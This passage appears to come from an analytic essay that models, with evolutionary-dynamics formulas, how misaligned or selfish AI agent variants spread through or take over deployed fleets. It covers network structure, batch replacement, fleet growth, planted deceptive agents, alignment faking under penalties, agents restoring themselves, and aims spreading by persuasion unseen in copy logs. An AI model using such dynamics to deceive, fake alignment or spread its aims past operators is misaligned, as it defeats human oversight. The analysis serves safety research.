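Zúñiga Bolívar notes a tension between the February results and the 12-agent tournaments, in which cooperation usually won, and leaves open whether the selection rule or the population size explains it. The revised study suggests that the game and the group size matter more. GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both sets of experiments. With the Default prompt, its aggressive agents took over only 2% of the noise-free tournaments that began with equal numbers. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies were the most common type in two of the three games,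 with 66% and 79% of users. A player in a two-person prisoner's dilemma can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a group of 64 this also hurts everyone else. The comparison between groups of 4 and 64 also supports this explanation, because only the group size differs, not the population size or the selection rule.

### Planting a deceptive agent

The experiment closest to introducing a single misaligned variant does not copy any agents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) placed one agent told to deceive among three told not to exploit anyone. All four used the model Gemma-3-12B. In each of 30 rounds, they could harvest apples or clean up the waste that reduces the harvest. When the agents could exchange messages, the deceptive one earned 7.13 points per round and the others 1.38. Without messages, it earned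 3.76 and they earned 2.14. The deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the others kept cleaning.

The two-type formula gives a rough takeover probability from these payoffs. Suppose the four agents are the whole population, fitness equals payoff, and the ratio of payoffs with two agents of each type lies between the ratios measured with one and three deceptive agents. A single deceptive agent would then have about an 80% chance of taking over with messages and about a 45% chance without them, compared with 25% for a neutral variant.

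The same instructions lead to a different result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a deceptive agent earns 1.63 points per round against a benevolent partner, while two benevolent agents earn 1.90 each. In a population of four, the deceptive agent's chance of taking over would be about 21%, slightly below that of a neutral variant, and among 100 agents it would be less than one in ten million. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference to the victims' ability to stop cooperating with the deceiver in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas in the apple game they have no way to keep it away from the apples.

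## When agents do not all meet one another equally

The calculations so far assume even mixing, meaning that every agent is equally likely to interact with every other and any agent's copy can replace any other agent. McAvoy and Hauert describe interactions and replacements with two separate networks, because the two can differ. In Chassang's farming model, barley growers trade only with hops growers, but a vacant barley farm always goes to a barley grower. A selfish variant that arises on one barley farm can therefore spread to other barley farms but never to the hops farms they trade with.

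Deployed agents often work in teams, sometimes under a coordinator that assigns tasks. A company may still fill a vacancy in one team with a copy of an agent from another team. Agents from two companies may also trade with each other all day even though neither company copies the other's agents. In that case, no variant can take over both companies by copying.

If a variant has constant fitness, only the replacement network affects its chance of taking over. If fitness comes from interactions, both networks matter.

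### Who can replace whom

*Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) introduced evolutionary graph theory, in which each agent occupies a position in a network. The process draws an agent to copy as before, but the copy can replace only a neighbour of that agent. A position's temperature is the sum of the probabilities that each neighbour, when copied, sends its copy there. Hot positions change occupants more often than cold ones.

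The isothermal theorem states that the formula for a constant advantage holds exactly when all positions have the same temperature. This covers any network with equally weighted two-way links in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. With 100 agents in a ring, a variant with r = 1.1 has the same 9.1% chance of taking over as in a well-mixed population. Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, found that the original proof wrongly assumed that the number of variants alone determines what can happen next, and they gave a proof that doesn't need that assumption.

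The theorem doesn't extend to games. McAvoy and Hauert give an example with 12 agents, each with three neighbours, in which a cooperator's chance of taking over depends on where it starts.

A network with one root is the other extreme. The root's copies eventually reach every other position, but no other agent's copy can replace the root. An operator who makes every new agent from one master agent has this kind of network. A variant is certain to take over if it starts in the master agent and can't if it starts anywhere else, so a randomly placed variant has a 1/N chance of taking over, whatever its fitness. If the network has two positions that no other agent's copy can replace, a variant that starts in a single agent can't take over.

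In a star network, one central agent is linked to all the others, which are linked only to it. To spread from one outer position to another, a variant has to replace the central agent and then send a copy back out before another agent's copy replaces it, so a fitness advantage helps it in both steps. Lieberman and colleagues showed that in a large star, a variant with relative fitness r has about the same chance of taking over as one with relative fitness r² in a well-mixed population. For r = 1.1, r² is 1.21, and the takeover chance rises from about 0.09 to 1 − 1/1.21, or about 0.17. A disadvantage is also amplified. With 100 agents and r = 0.9, the chance falls from three in a million to about two in ten billion.

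### Whether copying or removal comes first

These results assume that the operator first picks an agent to copy and then replaces one of its neighbours. This order is called birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, the operator first removes a random agent, and its neighbours then compete to fill the vacancy. In a well-mixed population of 100, the order hardly matters: a variant with r = 1.1 has a 9.1% chance if copying comes first and a 9.0% chance if removal does. On a star of 100 agents, it matters enormously:

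| Variant and starting position | Copying first | Removal first |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, centre | 0.01% | 50% |
| Neutral, outer position | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| r = 1.1, centre | 0.2% | 52% |
| r = 1.1, outer position | 17% | 0.6% |
| r = 1.1, random position | 17% | 1.1% |

If copying comes first, almost every new copy comes from an outer agent and replaces the central one, so a variant in the centre soon disappears. If removal comes first, the central agent is removed only once in 100 steps on average, and until then its copies fill every outer vacancy. Removal first seems the more natural description of a coordinator whose copies replace its workers. With that order, the star gives an advantageous variant little help on average, but a variant that starts as the coordinator has about an even chance of taking over, even with no advantage.

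The takeover chance also depends on where variants arise. If they come from copying errors and copying comes first, about 99 in 100 appear in the centre of the star, and the average for r = 1.1 is only about 0.4%. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* reports that the star stops amplifying an advantage when variants are more likely to start in the centre.

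*The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where operators sometimes copy first and sometimes remove first. If each order is equally likely at every step, a neutral variant has a 1/N chance of taking over from any position in any connected network with two-way links, and an advantageous variant has at least that chance. Mixing the orders doesn't always give a result between the two pure cases. In one network of five agents, a neutral variant in a particular position has a 19.4% chance if copying always comes first, 16.7% if removal always does, and 20% with an even mix.

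Few networks raise an advantageous variant's chance of takeover under both orders, reproduction first and removal first. Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, constructed large networks that do so for advantages below 20%. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (2019) proves that when removal always comes first, any such effect is limited and disappears once the variant's advantage is large enough.

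A variant might also influence which agents its copies replace, for instance by recommending that the operator retire agents unlike itself. In *The selective advantage of neighborhood-aware mutants in Moran process*, Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025) calculated the effect for a neutral variant whose copies always replace residents. Among 100 well-mixed agents, the variant's chance of takeover is about 8% instead of 1%. On a large ring, the chance approaches one third.

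### When neighbours help cooperators

Networks can change which behaviour selection favours. Suppose a cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, while a defector gives nothing. Defectors always do better in a well-mixed population. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that if every agent has k neighbours, selection favours cooperators when

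$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

The reason is that copies stay near their parents. A cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has, so it receives more help.

The rule requires weak selection, a population much larger than k, the same network for interactions and replacements, and removal before copying. If agents compare themselves with their neighbours and may keep their own behaviour, the threshold is k + 2. If copying comes first, selection never favours cooperators. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, published in 2022, gives the threshold for a population of N agents as (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With 100 agents, this is 4.3 for four neighbours and 12.3 for ten, and with 50 neighbours or more, selection can't favour cooperators however large the benefit.

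Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, extended the analysis to networks in which agents have different numbers of neighbours. Their method follows the ancestry of two agents backwards in time. Each line of descent moves randomly from neighbour to neighbour, and the two lines eventually meet at a common ancestor. The average meeting times for all pairs come from a system of linear equations, 4,950 of them for 100 agents. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for agents one, two and three random steps apart. Under weak selection, the threshold is

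$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}$$

Agents two steps apart matter because they compete to fill the same vacancies. A cooperator has to earn more than these rivals, who receive help from agents three steps away from the cooperator.

On a star, t₁ and t₃ are equal, so selection can't favour cooperators. Joining two large stars at their centres lowers the threshold to 2.5. Allen and colleagues found that cooperators do best where agents have strong mutual ties, and that the average number of neighbours alone doesn't determine the threshold. In simulations, the formula remained accurate when cooperation reduced fitness by 2.5%. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) showed that if all positions have the same total link weight, the network's effect depends only on its "effective degree", a single number that measures how many neighbours each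 agent effectively has.

### How clustering shelters selfish agents

Clustering helps any type that does well with its own kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps cooperators. In the sharing game, it also helps selfish agents, because they trade successfully with one another but seldom meet under random matching while they are rare.

Suppose instead that an agent meets its own type with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. If selfish agents make up a share x of the population and the rest are enforcers, the average payoffs are

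$$\pi_S = a+(1-a)x, \qquad \pi_E = (1-s)\bigl[1-(1-a)x\bigr]$$

When selfish agents are rare, they earn a and enforcers earn 1 − s. A rare selfish type therefore gains on the enforcers when

$$a > 1-s$$

Smaller values of a also help it, by lowering the invasion barrier. With 100 agents, s = 0.5, fitness equal to payoff and the usual well-mixed replacement, the two-type formula gives:

| Extra chance a of meeting one's own type | Invasion barrier | One selfish agent's chance of taking over |
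|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.0003% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.07% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | none | 9.7% |

At a = 0.4, a selfish agent is still at a disadvantage when it first appears, but its chance of taking over is almost twice the neutral benchmark.

The same clustering protects cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma when a is greater than c/b. If a = 0.4, cooperators can spread when the benefit b of their help is three times its cost c. But at the same a, selfish agents can also spread among enforcers who give away 70% of their product. An operator who groups agents to encourage cooperation could therefore weaken the enforcers' protection. Unconditional sharers weaken it further. If s = 0.5, they lower the value of a above which a rare selfish type gains from 0.5 to 0.29 when they make up 30% of the residents.

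The table is calculated with *a* held constant as selfish agents spread. Whether it stays constant depends on where the operator puts new copies. Suppose 100 enforcers work in ten teams of ten, with 60% of meetings inside the team and the rest with random agents from the whole company. A bad edit to a shared file turns one entire team selfish. Its members earn 0.64 on average, against 0.48 for enforcers in other teams. If all agents met one another equally often, the ten selfish agents would earn 0.10 and the enforcers 0.45.

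However, a selfish agent's copy that fills a vacancy in another team works with nine enforcers and earns only about 0.04. Copies lose the protection of the selfish team when they join other teams, so selfish agents can't easily take over the company. Takeover becomes easier if the operator duplicates whole teams or assigns agents with similar instructions to work together, because the copies then keep their selfish partners. A constant a is a reasonable approximation for such an operator.

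When copies stay next to their parents, clusters form without any deliberate grouping. Putting the sharing game's payoffs into the general conditions that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived shows that weak selection favours a single selfish agent among enforcers when

$$s > \frac{k-2}{2k-1}$$

The threshold is 0.29 for four neighbours and 0.42 for ten, and it approaches the well-mixed value of 0.5 as k grows. It is the same whether copying or removal comes first, or agents imitate their neighbours. Selfish agents therefore benefit from local replacement even under birth-death updating, where cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma do not benefit. The benefit is small under weak selection. With 100 agents, four neighbours each, s = 0.5 and w = 0.01 applied to average payoffs, the selfish agent's chance of taking over rises from about 1% to 1.08%.

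### The networks that agents form

The available data on agent networks come mostly from open platforms. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) analyses trust links among 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a communication network for AI agents. Agents had about 6.3 links on average, and the best-connected had 39. If every agent had six neighbours, the threshold for s would be 0.36, but calculating it for such an uneven network requires the method of Allen and colleagues. The study didn't test whether similar agents tend to link up, which a modeller would need to know to estimate a.

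Links are even more uneven on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a median of 5 links per agent, an average of 19 and a maximum of 16,879. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the network divides into communities more clearly than random networks with the same numbers of links per agent. Such communities could protect a variant if its copies stayed in one of them. A few agents attract much of the activity, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no lasting centres of influence, so a star with a permanent centre would model the platform poorly.

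Few of the links between agents on Moltbook are mutual. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* puts the share at 12.9%, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts it at 1.0% when a link means that one agent commented on another's post. Cooperation does best with strong mutual ties, so these low shares are unpromising for it. But commenting is different from trading, and neither comments nor trust links show whose copy replaces whom. A company's teams, with fixed tasks and coordinators, may also look very different from an open platform.

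### What a modeller needs to measure

To estimate a, a modeller needs a log of which agents meet. If a type makes up a share x of the population and accounts for a share m of its own members' meetings, then

$$a = \frac{m-x}{1-x}$$

For example, if 5% of agents belong to a type and 24% of their meetings are with one another, a is 0.2. The log has to include refused trades. Enforcers refuse selfish agents, so in a population of the two, selfish agents complete trades only with one another. A log of only completed trades would therefore give a = 1 even if agents met at random. Before any selfish variant exists, the operator can measure how often agents copied from the same parent meet, compared with chance.

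To map the replacement network, the operator should record which agent it copied, which agent the copy replaced, and whether it first chose the agent to copy or the agent to remove. It should also record where altered instructions first appear, since a variant's chance of taking over can differ a hundredfold depending on whether it starts in a coordinator or a worker. If any agent's copy can fill any vacancy and a is close to zero, the well-mixed formulas are good enough.

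## When copies are replaced in batches or their number changes

The Moran process replaces one agent at a time and keeps the population size fixed, but operators of deployed agents often replace many at once or change how many they run. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). Three days later, the company began restoring an earlier version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The trait didn't have to spread from a single copy, because the update delivered it to users all at once. When an operator updates all its agents together, the chance that they all become misaligned equals the chance that the new version is misaligned, regardless of how many agents there are.

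Companies also withdraw whole models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to make room for new ones and that users then have to switch. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A retired model could be restored, because Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But restoring old weights doesn't remove an aim stored in an agent's notes. Operators also start more instances when demand rises and shut some down when it falls.

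### Replacing part of the population at once

The opposite extreme from the Moran process is the Wright-Fisher model, which replaces the whole population in every step. Each new agent gets its parent from a separate spin of the roulette wheel, and none of the old agents stay. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, connected the two models by letting the operator replace any fraction φ of the population per step. If a variant's fitness is 1 + σ and a resident's is 1, a single variant takes over a large population with probability

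$$\rho_1 \approx \frac{2\sigma}{2-\varphi}$$

This holds when σ is small but Nσ is large. Replacing one copy at a time makes φ almost zero and gives σ, while replacing all of them at once gives 2σ. Replacing 40% at a time, as in Chassang's farm simulations, gives 1.25σ.

Selection is more effective when agents are replaced in large batches, because luck matters less. Under the Moran rule, an ordinary agent is equally likely to be copied or removed at its next event, so half of all agents are removed without leaving a copy, while a few last long enough to leave many. In the Wright-Fisher model, every agent lasts exactly one step, and only about 37% leave no copies. Agents leave one copy on average in both models, but the variance is 2 under the Moran rule and 1 under Wright-Fisher. The takeover chance is 2σ divided by this variance, according to a formula that goes back to the biologist J.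 B. S. Haldane. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* extends the formula to populations that produce many offspring each season and keep a small random sample, much as an operator might generate many candidate agents and deploy a few.

In a population of 100 agents, replacing every agent at once (the Wright-Fisher rule) instead of one at a time (the Moran rule) raises the takeover chance of a variant with a 10% advantage from 9% to about 18%. It lowers the chance for a variant with a 10% handicap from three in a million to about two in ten billion. Drift is also slower under Wright-Fisher, so a neutral variant that takes over needs about 200 complete turnovers of the population, compared with about 100 under Moran.

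The same pattern holds for some games. *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues, 2016) proves upper and lower bounds for variants that earn more than residents in every mix. The bounds have the same form as the Moran formula for a constant advantage, so such a variant's chance of taking over does not fall to zero as the population grows. With s = 0.5 and fitness equal to payoff, a selfish agent among 100 unconditional sharers has about an 80% chance of taking over under full replacement and about 50% under the Moran rule.

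Replacing agents in batches therefore makes a takeover more likely for variants with an advantage and less likely for variants with a handicap, provided that each new agent gets its own parent.

### When one agent is the parent of many

An operator might instead copy one agent many times. In the extreme case, the operator picks one of 100 running instances at random and replaces the whole fleet with copies of it. A lone selfish agent among 99 enforcers then takes over whenever the operator picks it, which has probability 0.01, compared with about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ under one-at-a-time replacement. The enforcers' refusals protect the population only if selection has many chances to act, and it has none when the operator fills the fleet from a single random pick.

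The table compares the replacement rules for a single variant among 100 agents. The last column again assumes s = 0.5 and fitness equal to payoff.

| Replacement rule | 10% advantage | 10% handicap | Selfish agent among enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 9.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Whole population, separate parents | 18% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | lower still |
| Whole population, one random parent | 1% | 1% | 1% |
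| Whole population, one parent chosen by fitness | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Whole population, from a clean saved version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the operator spins the roulette wheel once and fills the whole fleet with copies of the winner. The spin takes fitness into account, but a selfish agent still has a far better chance of taking over than it would against enforcers under gradual replacement.

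Even rare reseeding can account for most of the risk. Suppose the operator normally replaces agents one at a time, but at each step there is a one in 1,000 chance of reseeding the fleet from a random agent. A lone selfish agent among enforcers usually lasts about 100 steps before the operator removes it by chance. It therefore has about a 9% chance of still being there when a reseeding occurs, and then a 1% chance of being the source. Its chance of taking over is about 0.09%, almost all of it due to reseeding.

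Restoring the whole fleet from a clean saved version removes the variant with certainty, even after a takeover. Fixation is then no longer permanent, so the operator needs to know how long a misaligned population would run before someone notices and restores the old version. If the operator saves a copy of a random running agent when 5% of the fleet is misaligned, there is a 5% chance that every later restoration from that copy will produce a fully misaligned fleet.

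Population geneticists have models for less extreme cases. *Exchangeable coalescents beyond the Cannings class* describes one in which a random individual's copies replace a random fraction of the population at each step. *The equilibrium allele frequency distribution for a population with reproductive skew* (2013) notes that such a model reduces to the Moran process when the parent always adds one copy of itself. The more copies a parent adds at once, the more the outcome depends on which agent happens to be the parent.

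Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2023), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population*, calculated how much this weakens selection. In their model, the chance that a parent leaves at least k copies falls roughly as k to the power −α, with α between 1 and 2. At α = 1.5, families 100 times as large are about 1,000 times as rare. The large families arise regardless of type, but the advantageous type also makes some extra copies at rate σ. In a large population, a single advantageous variant takes over with probability

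$$\rho_1 \approx (\alpha\sigma)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As α approaches 2, this probability approaches 2σ, or 2% for σ = 0.01. At α = 1.5, it is only about 0.02%. Both figures hold only if the population is large enough for selection to outweigh drift, which at α = 1.5 and σ = 0.01 means far more than 10,000 agents. In a population of a million, 0.02% is still over 200 times the neutral benchmark, so selection still matters, but the same advantage helps a variant much less than it does when α is near 2.

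When an operator copies one agent many times, a misaligned variant with an advantage is less likely to spread, but this also weakens the selection that would otherwise remove a variant with a handicap. Choosing several parents for each batch avoids this weakening, and copying from a clean saved version keeps either kind of variant from spreading.

### When the number of agents changes

In a growing fleet, a variant can survive forever without taking over. The fixation probability then leaves out most of the risk, and the chance that the variant's descendants never die out is a more useful measure.

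While the variant is rare, we can treat its copies as independent of one another. Suppose the operator copies each of them at rate b and removes each at rate d. Let z be the chance that the descendants of one copy eventually die out. The next event is a removal with probability d/(b + d). Otherwise it is a copying, after which two separate lines must both die out, so

$$z = \frac{d}{b+d}+\frac{b}{b+d}\,z^2$$

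The solutions are 1 and d/b. If copying is faster than removal, the smaller one is the right one, and the survival probability is

$$1-\frac{d}{b}$$

Otherwise extinction is certain. *The rate of beneficial mutations surfing on the wave* (2011) uses a similar calculation for mutants in a population expanding into new territory. In a large population of fixed size, b/d is the relative fitness r, which gives the usual limit 1 − 1/r.

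If a fleet of 100 grows because the operator copies every agent 1.2 times as fast as it removes them, a neutral variant has a 17% chance of surviving indefinitely. Its chance of fixation is only about two in a billion, because the other 99 agents and all their descendants would have to die out. Its expected share of the population stays at 1%. That average includes the 83% of cases in which the variant disappears, so a surviving variant makes up about 6% of the fleet on average.

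Growth also helps variants that do worse than the residents to survive. With a 10% handicap, a variant's copying rate is still 1.08 times its removal rate, which gives it a 7% chance of survival. If it survives, its share of the fleet shrinks towards zero while the number of misaligned agents keeps rising. An operator who tracks only the share would conclude that the problem was going away.

Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, derived a simple rule for populations that replace each generation at once. If the population grows by a fraction γ per generation, a variant with a small advantage σ survives with probability of about

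$$2(\sigma+\gamma)$$

A negative γ describes a shrinking population. Otto and Whitlock call this a fixation probability, but they define it as the chance that the variant still has descendants after a very long time. With one-at-a-time replacement, the factor of 2 disappears. The table gives their numerical results:

| Change in population per generation | Advantage of 0.1% | Advantage of 1% |
|---|---|---|
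| +1% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| +0.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| −0.1% | dies out | 1.8% |
| −1% | dies out | dies out |

At constant size, the chances would be about 0.2% for the weaker variant and 2% for the stronger one. Growth of 1% per generation therefore raises the weaker variant's chance about elevenfold but only doubles the stronger one's.

No fleet grows forever, so Otto and Whitlock also considered growth that slows as the population approaches a maximum size K. With N agents at present and an initial growth rate γ, the chance is about

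$$\frac{2\sigma K(\sigma+\gamma)}{\sigma K+\gamma N}$$

Let σ and γ both be 1% and K be 10,000. A variant has a 4% chance of taking over if it appears when the fleet has 100 agents, and a 2% chance if it appears at full size. If it instead appears in a fleet of 10,000 that is shrinking towards 1,000, the chance is about 0.4%. The rule is accurate when σ and γ are below about 0.1.

Fleet size often rises and falls with demand. If a cycle is short compared with 1/σ generations, a variant's survival chance is about 2σ times the harmonic mean of the fleet size, divided by the size when the variant appears. For a fleet that varies smoothly between 100 and 300 agents, the harmonic mean is 173. With σ = 0.01, a variant has a 3.5% chance of surviving if it appears when the fleet is smallest and a 1.2% chance if it appears when the fleet is largest, so a bad edit is most dangerous just before the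 operator scales up.

All this assumes that the operator expands the fleet by copying running agents. If the new instances come from a clean template, growth adds only residents and doesn't help the variant.

When fitness depends on the mix of types, the speed of growth also matters. In *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016) simulated populations that started with one mutant among 100 individuals. In one set of runs, each type did better when common, and selection favoured the mutant only once it made up more than 20% of the population. With weak selection, the mutant took over most often when the population grew at a moderate rate. It could pass 20% by chance while the population was small, and growth then reduced the effect of chance, so the mutant was less likely to drop below 20% again. Very fast growth made takeover almost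 impossible, because the mutant had too little time to reach 20%.

The one-third law can therefore fail in a growing population. Ashcroft and colleagues found cases in which selection helped a mutant even though its barrier was at or above one third. Enforcers who give away half their product have a barrier of exactly one third. Under the law, weak selection should be about neutral for them, but growth could make it favour the selfish type.

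Growth has a different effect on types that can coexist, such as residents and the free-riding variant. At constant size, one type eventually disappears, even if this takes centuries. In the fast-growing populations that Ashcroft and colleagues simulated, random fluctuations became too small to eliminate either type, and some runs appeared to settle into permanent coexistence.

### When copies fail together

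So far, except in reseeding, chance has affected each agent independently. Copies that share a model or a data centre can also succeed or fail together, and then the type with the highest average success can still disappear. For example, a type that doubles in each of nine generations and loses 99.9% of its members in the tenth leaves an average of 1.8 copies per agent per generation, yet ends up with about half its original number. The outcome depends on long-run growth, which is calculated by multiplying the growth factors of all the generations together.

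Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an example in which the environment rewards agents for completing their task in 80% of generations and for following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Only agents that took the rewarded action leave copies. A type that always pursues the task is rewarded most often, but it dies out the first time conduct is rewarded, so its chance of lasting ten generations is 11%. In the type that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, although a copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time on average. The exact split depends on the assumption that unrewarded agents leave no copies.

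Lo and Zhao apply this idea to alignment. In their model, an aligned instance gives up a fraction c of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to make copies. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and with probability p a shared failure hits all instances. After a failure, the number of copies an instance leaves depends on how far it can restore itself and on whether humans restore it. Humans restore aligned instances with probability τ and self-directed ones with probability 1 − τ, where τ is the accuracy of their targeting. If they target well, alignment works like insurance, because aligned instances give up resources in normal times but are more likely to be restored after a failure.

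Let h be the instances' own capacity for restoration as a fraction of what humans provide. Without any extra human rewards in normal times, the type that grows fastest acts aligned in a share of its instances equal to

$$\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\,\frac{(1-\tau)+h}{2\tau-1}$$

(or 0 or 1 if the result falls outside that range). The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what it loses because humans restore some self-directed instances by mistake and because instances can restore themselves. Setting the share to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some alignment only if targeting is more accurate than

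$$\tau_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)c(1+h)+p}{(1-p)c+2p}$$

or, equivalently, if the capacity for self-restoration is below

$$h_{\max}=\frac{(2\tau-1)p}{(1-p)c}-(1-\tau)$$

Take a 2% chance of failure per cycle and an alignment cost of 10%. If instances can't restore themselves at all, humans must target with more than 85.5% accuracy. The table shows how little room there is above that:

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share with no self-restoration | Self-restoration at which alignment disappears |
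|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% of human capacity |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0 | none needed |

Even in the best case, four in five instances are self-directed, because protection against a rare event can't make up for a large, regular loss of copies. Rewards in normal times could have a much larger effect. If humans target rewards with 90% accuracy and the rewards add 12.5% to an instance's normal output of copies, they offset the 10% loss from full alignment, and selection favours full alignment.

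The protection depends on what humans choose to restore. OpenAI brought back an earlier GPT-4o in response to the newer version's behaviour, which is the kind of targeting the mathematical model requires. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 after its retirement because it was popular. Popularity may be a poor guide to alignment, especially if users like models that flatter them. Restoring every model regardless of its behaviour would give no incentive for alignment.

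Lo and Zhao identify several ways in which the protection can weaken. Types may put resources into restoring themselves, and once this yields more restoration per unit of resources than alignment does, selection switches abruptly from alignment to self-reliance. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect if humans have only a fixed capacity to share among all instances. Suppose self-restoration starts at 5% of human capacity per instance. With perfect targeting and the figures above, the incentive to align disappears once the population grows a little more than fourfold.

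Human targeting may disappear too. Checking AI systems' behavior takes resources, and if everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, those who skip the checks do better. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans over generations, which seems too slow to be the main concern. But companies that compete on cost could face the same problem much sooner.

Penalties for self-directed behaviour are an alternative to targeted restoration, but they work only within a limited range. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, alignment lowers an instance's fitness by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping control by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of an instance's copies. Above that range, faking wins, because fakers avoid the penalties that honest instances sometimes receive by mistake.

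Once controls end, alignment can fade quickly. If alignment carries a 5% disadvantage per cycle and humans no longer target their help, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed agents falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles. Brennan and colleagues find a similar weakness in agents that learn good conduct from human rewards, since later training that rewards only task performance can undo it. Undoing it takes longer when an agent has accumulated more experience with humans, unless its memory is limited.

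Nobody knows the values of p, c and h for real systems, so these thresholds are only illustrative. The model also assumes an unlimited number of instances of each type, so chance can't eliminate a rare type as it can in the Moran process.

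## When behaviour spreads between agents without copying

In the model so far, a type can become more common only if the operator copies one of its members or a mutation produces a new one. Agents that share messages, files or memory can also pick up aims from one another. As Chassang notes, this happened through shared messages in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, apparently without any agent copying itself in full.

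Through this horizontal spread, a type can become common even if the operator rarely copies it. A selfish agent among enforcers earns almost nothing, so the operator hardly ever copies it. But if it persuades two other agents to adopt its aim before the operator deletes it, the number of selfish agents still goes up. The whole population could become selfish even though every agent in it descends from enforcers. In this section, a takeover therefore means that every agent has the selfish aim, whatever its ancestry. An operator's records of which agent it copied from which would not reveal such a takeover.

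### Adding persuasion to the two-type formula

Suppose a fraction h of steps are attempts at persuasion, and the rest are ordinary Moran steps. In a persuasion step, we draw a speaker and a listener at random. A selfish speaker converts an enforcer with probability q_S, and an enforcer converts a selfish listener with probability q_E. Let f be a selfish agent's fitness, g an enforcer's, and m the population's mean fitness. With i selfish agents, the chances of gaining and losing one are

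$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{i(N-i)}{N^2}\left[(1-h)\frac{f}{m}+h\,q_S\right], \qquad \text{loss}_i = \frac{i(N-i)}{N^2}\left[(1-h)\frac{g}{m}+h\,q_E\right]$$

The factor in front is the same in both because a selfish speaker meets an enforcer exactly as often as an enforcer speaker meets a selfish agent. Dividing gives

$$\frac{\text{loss}_i}{\text{gain}_i} = \frac{(1-h)\,g/m + h\,q_E}{(1-h)\,f/m + h\,q_S}$$

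This ratio is the old g/f when h = 0 and q_E/q_S at every count when h = 1, so persuasion alone works like a constant advantage of r = q_S/q_E. The two-type formula depends only on the ratio of losses to gains, so we can substitute the new ratio. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* generalises the fixation probability similarly, by allowing arbitrary chances of gain and loss.

In a large population of enforcers, a rare selfish agent has f close to 0, and g is almost equal to m. The selfish type then tends to spread if

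$$h\,q_S > 1-h+h\,q_E$$

If selfish agents always persuade and enforcers never do, the threshold is h = 1/2, or one attempt at persuasion per replacement. At that rate, a selfish agent converts one listener on average before the operator deletes it. The next table gives the results for this one-way persuasion, with 100 agents, s = 0.5 and fitness equal to payoff:

| Share of persuasion steps h | Invasion barrier | One selfish agent's chance of taking over |
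|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.2 | 28% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.4 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | none | 9% |
| 0.6 | none | 34% |

Real persuasion would usually fail, but agents may exchange many messages between replacements. The condition above is met exactly when there are more than 1/(q_S − q_E) attempts per replacement. If a selfish agent succeeds in 0.3% of attempts and an enforcer in 0.1%, the threshold is 500 attempts per replacement. A busy fleet in which the operator replaces one agent a day could easily exceed that. However, the formula treats attempts as independent, whereas an agent that has rejected an argument once may reject it every time, however often it is repeated.

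Persuasion weakens the enforcers' protection even when both types are equally persuasive. If there are ten persuasion attempts per replacement and all of them succeed, a single selfish agent's chance of taking over a population of 100 rises to about 0.4%. Most changes of type are then random, so the enforcers' refusal to trade matters much less. Enforcers could protect themselves by also ignoring messages from selfish agents, which would reduce q_S to zero.

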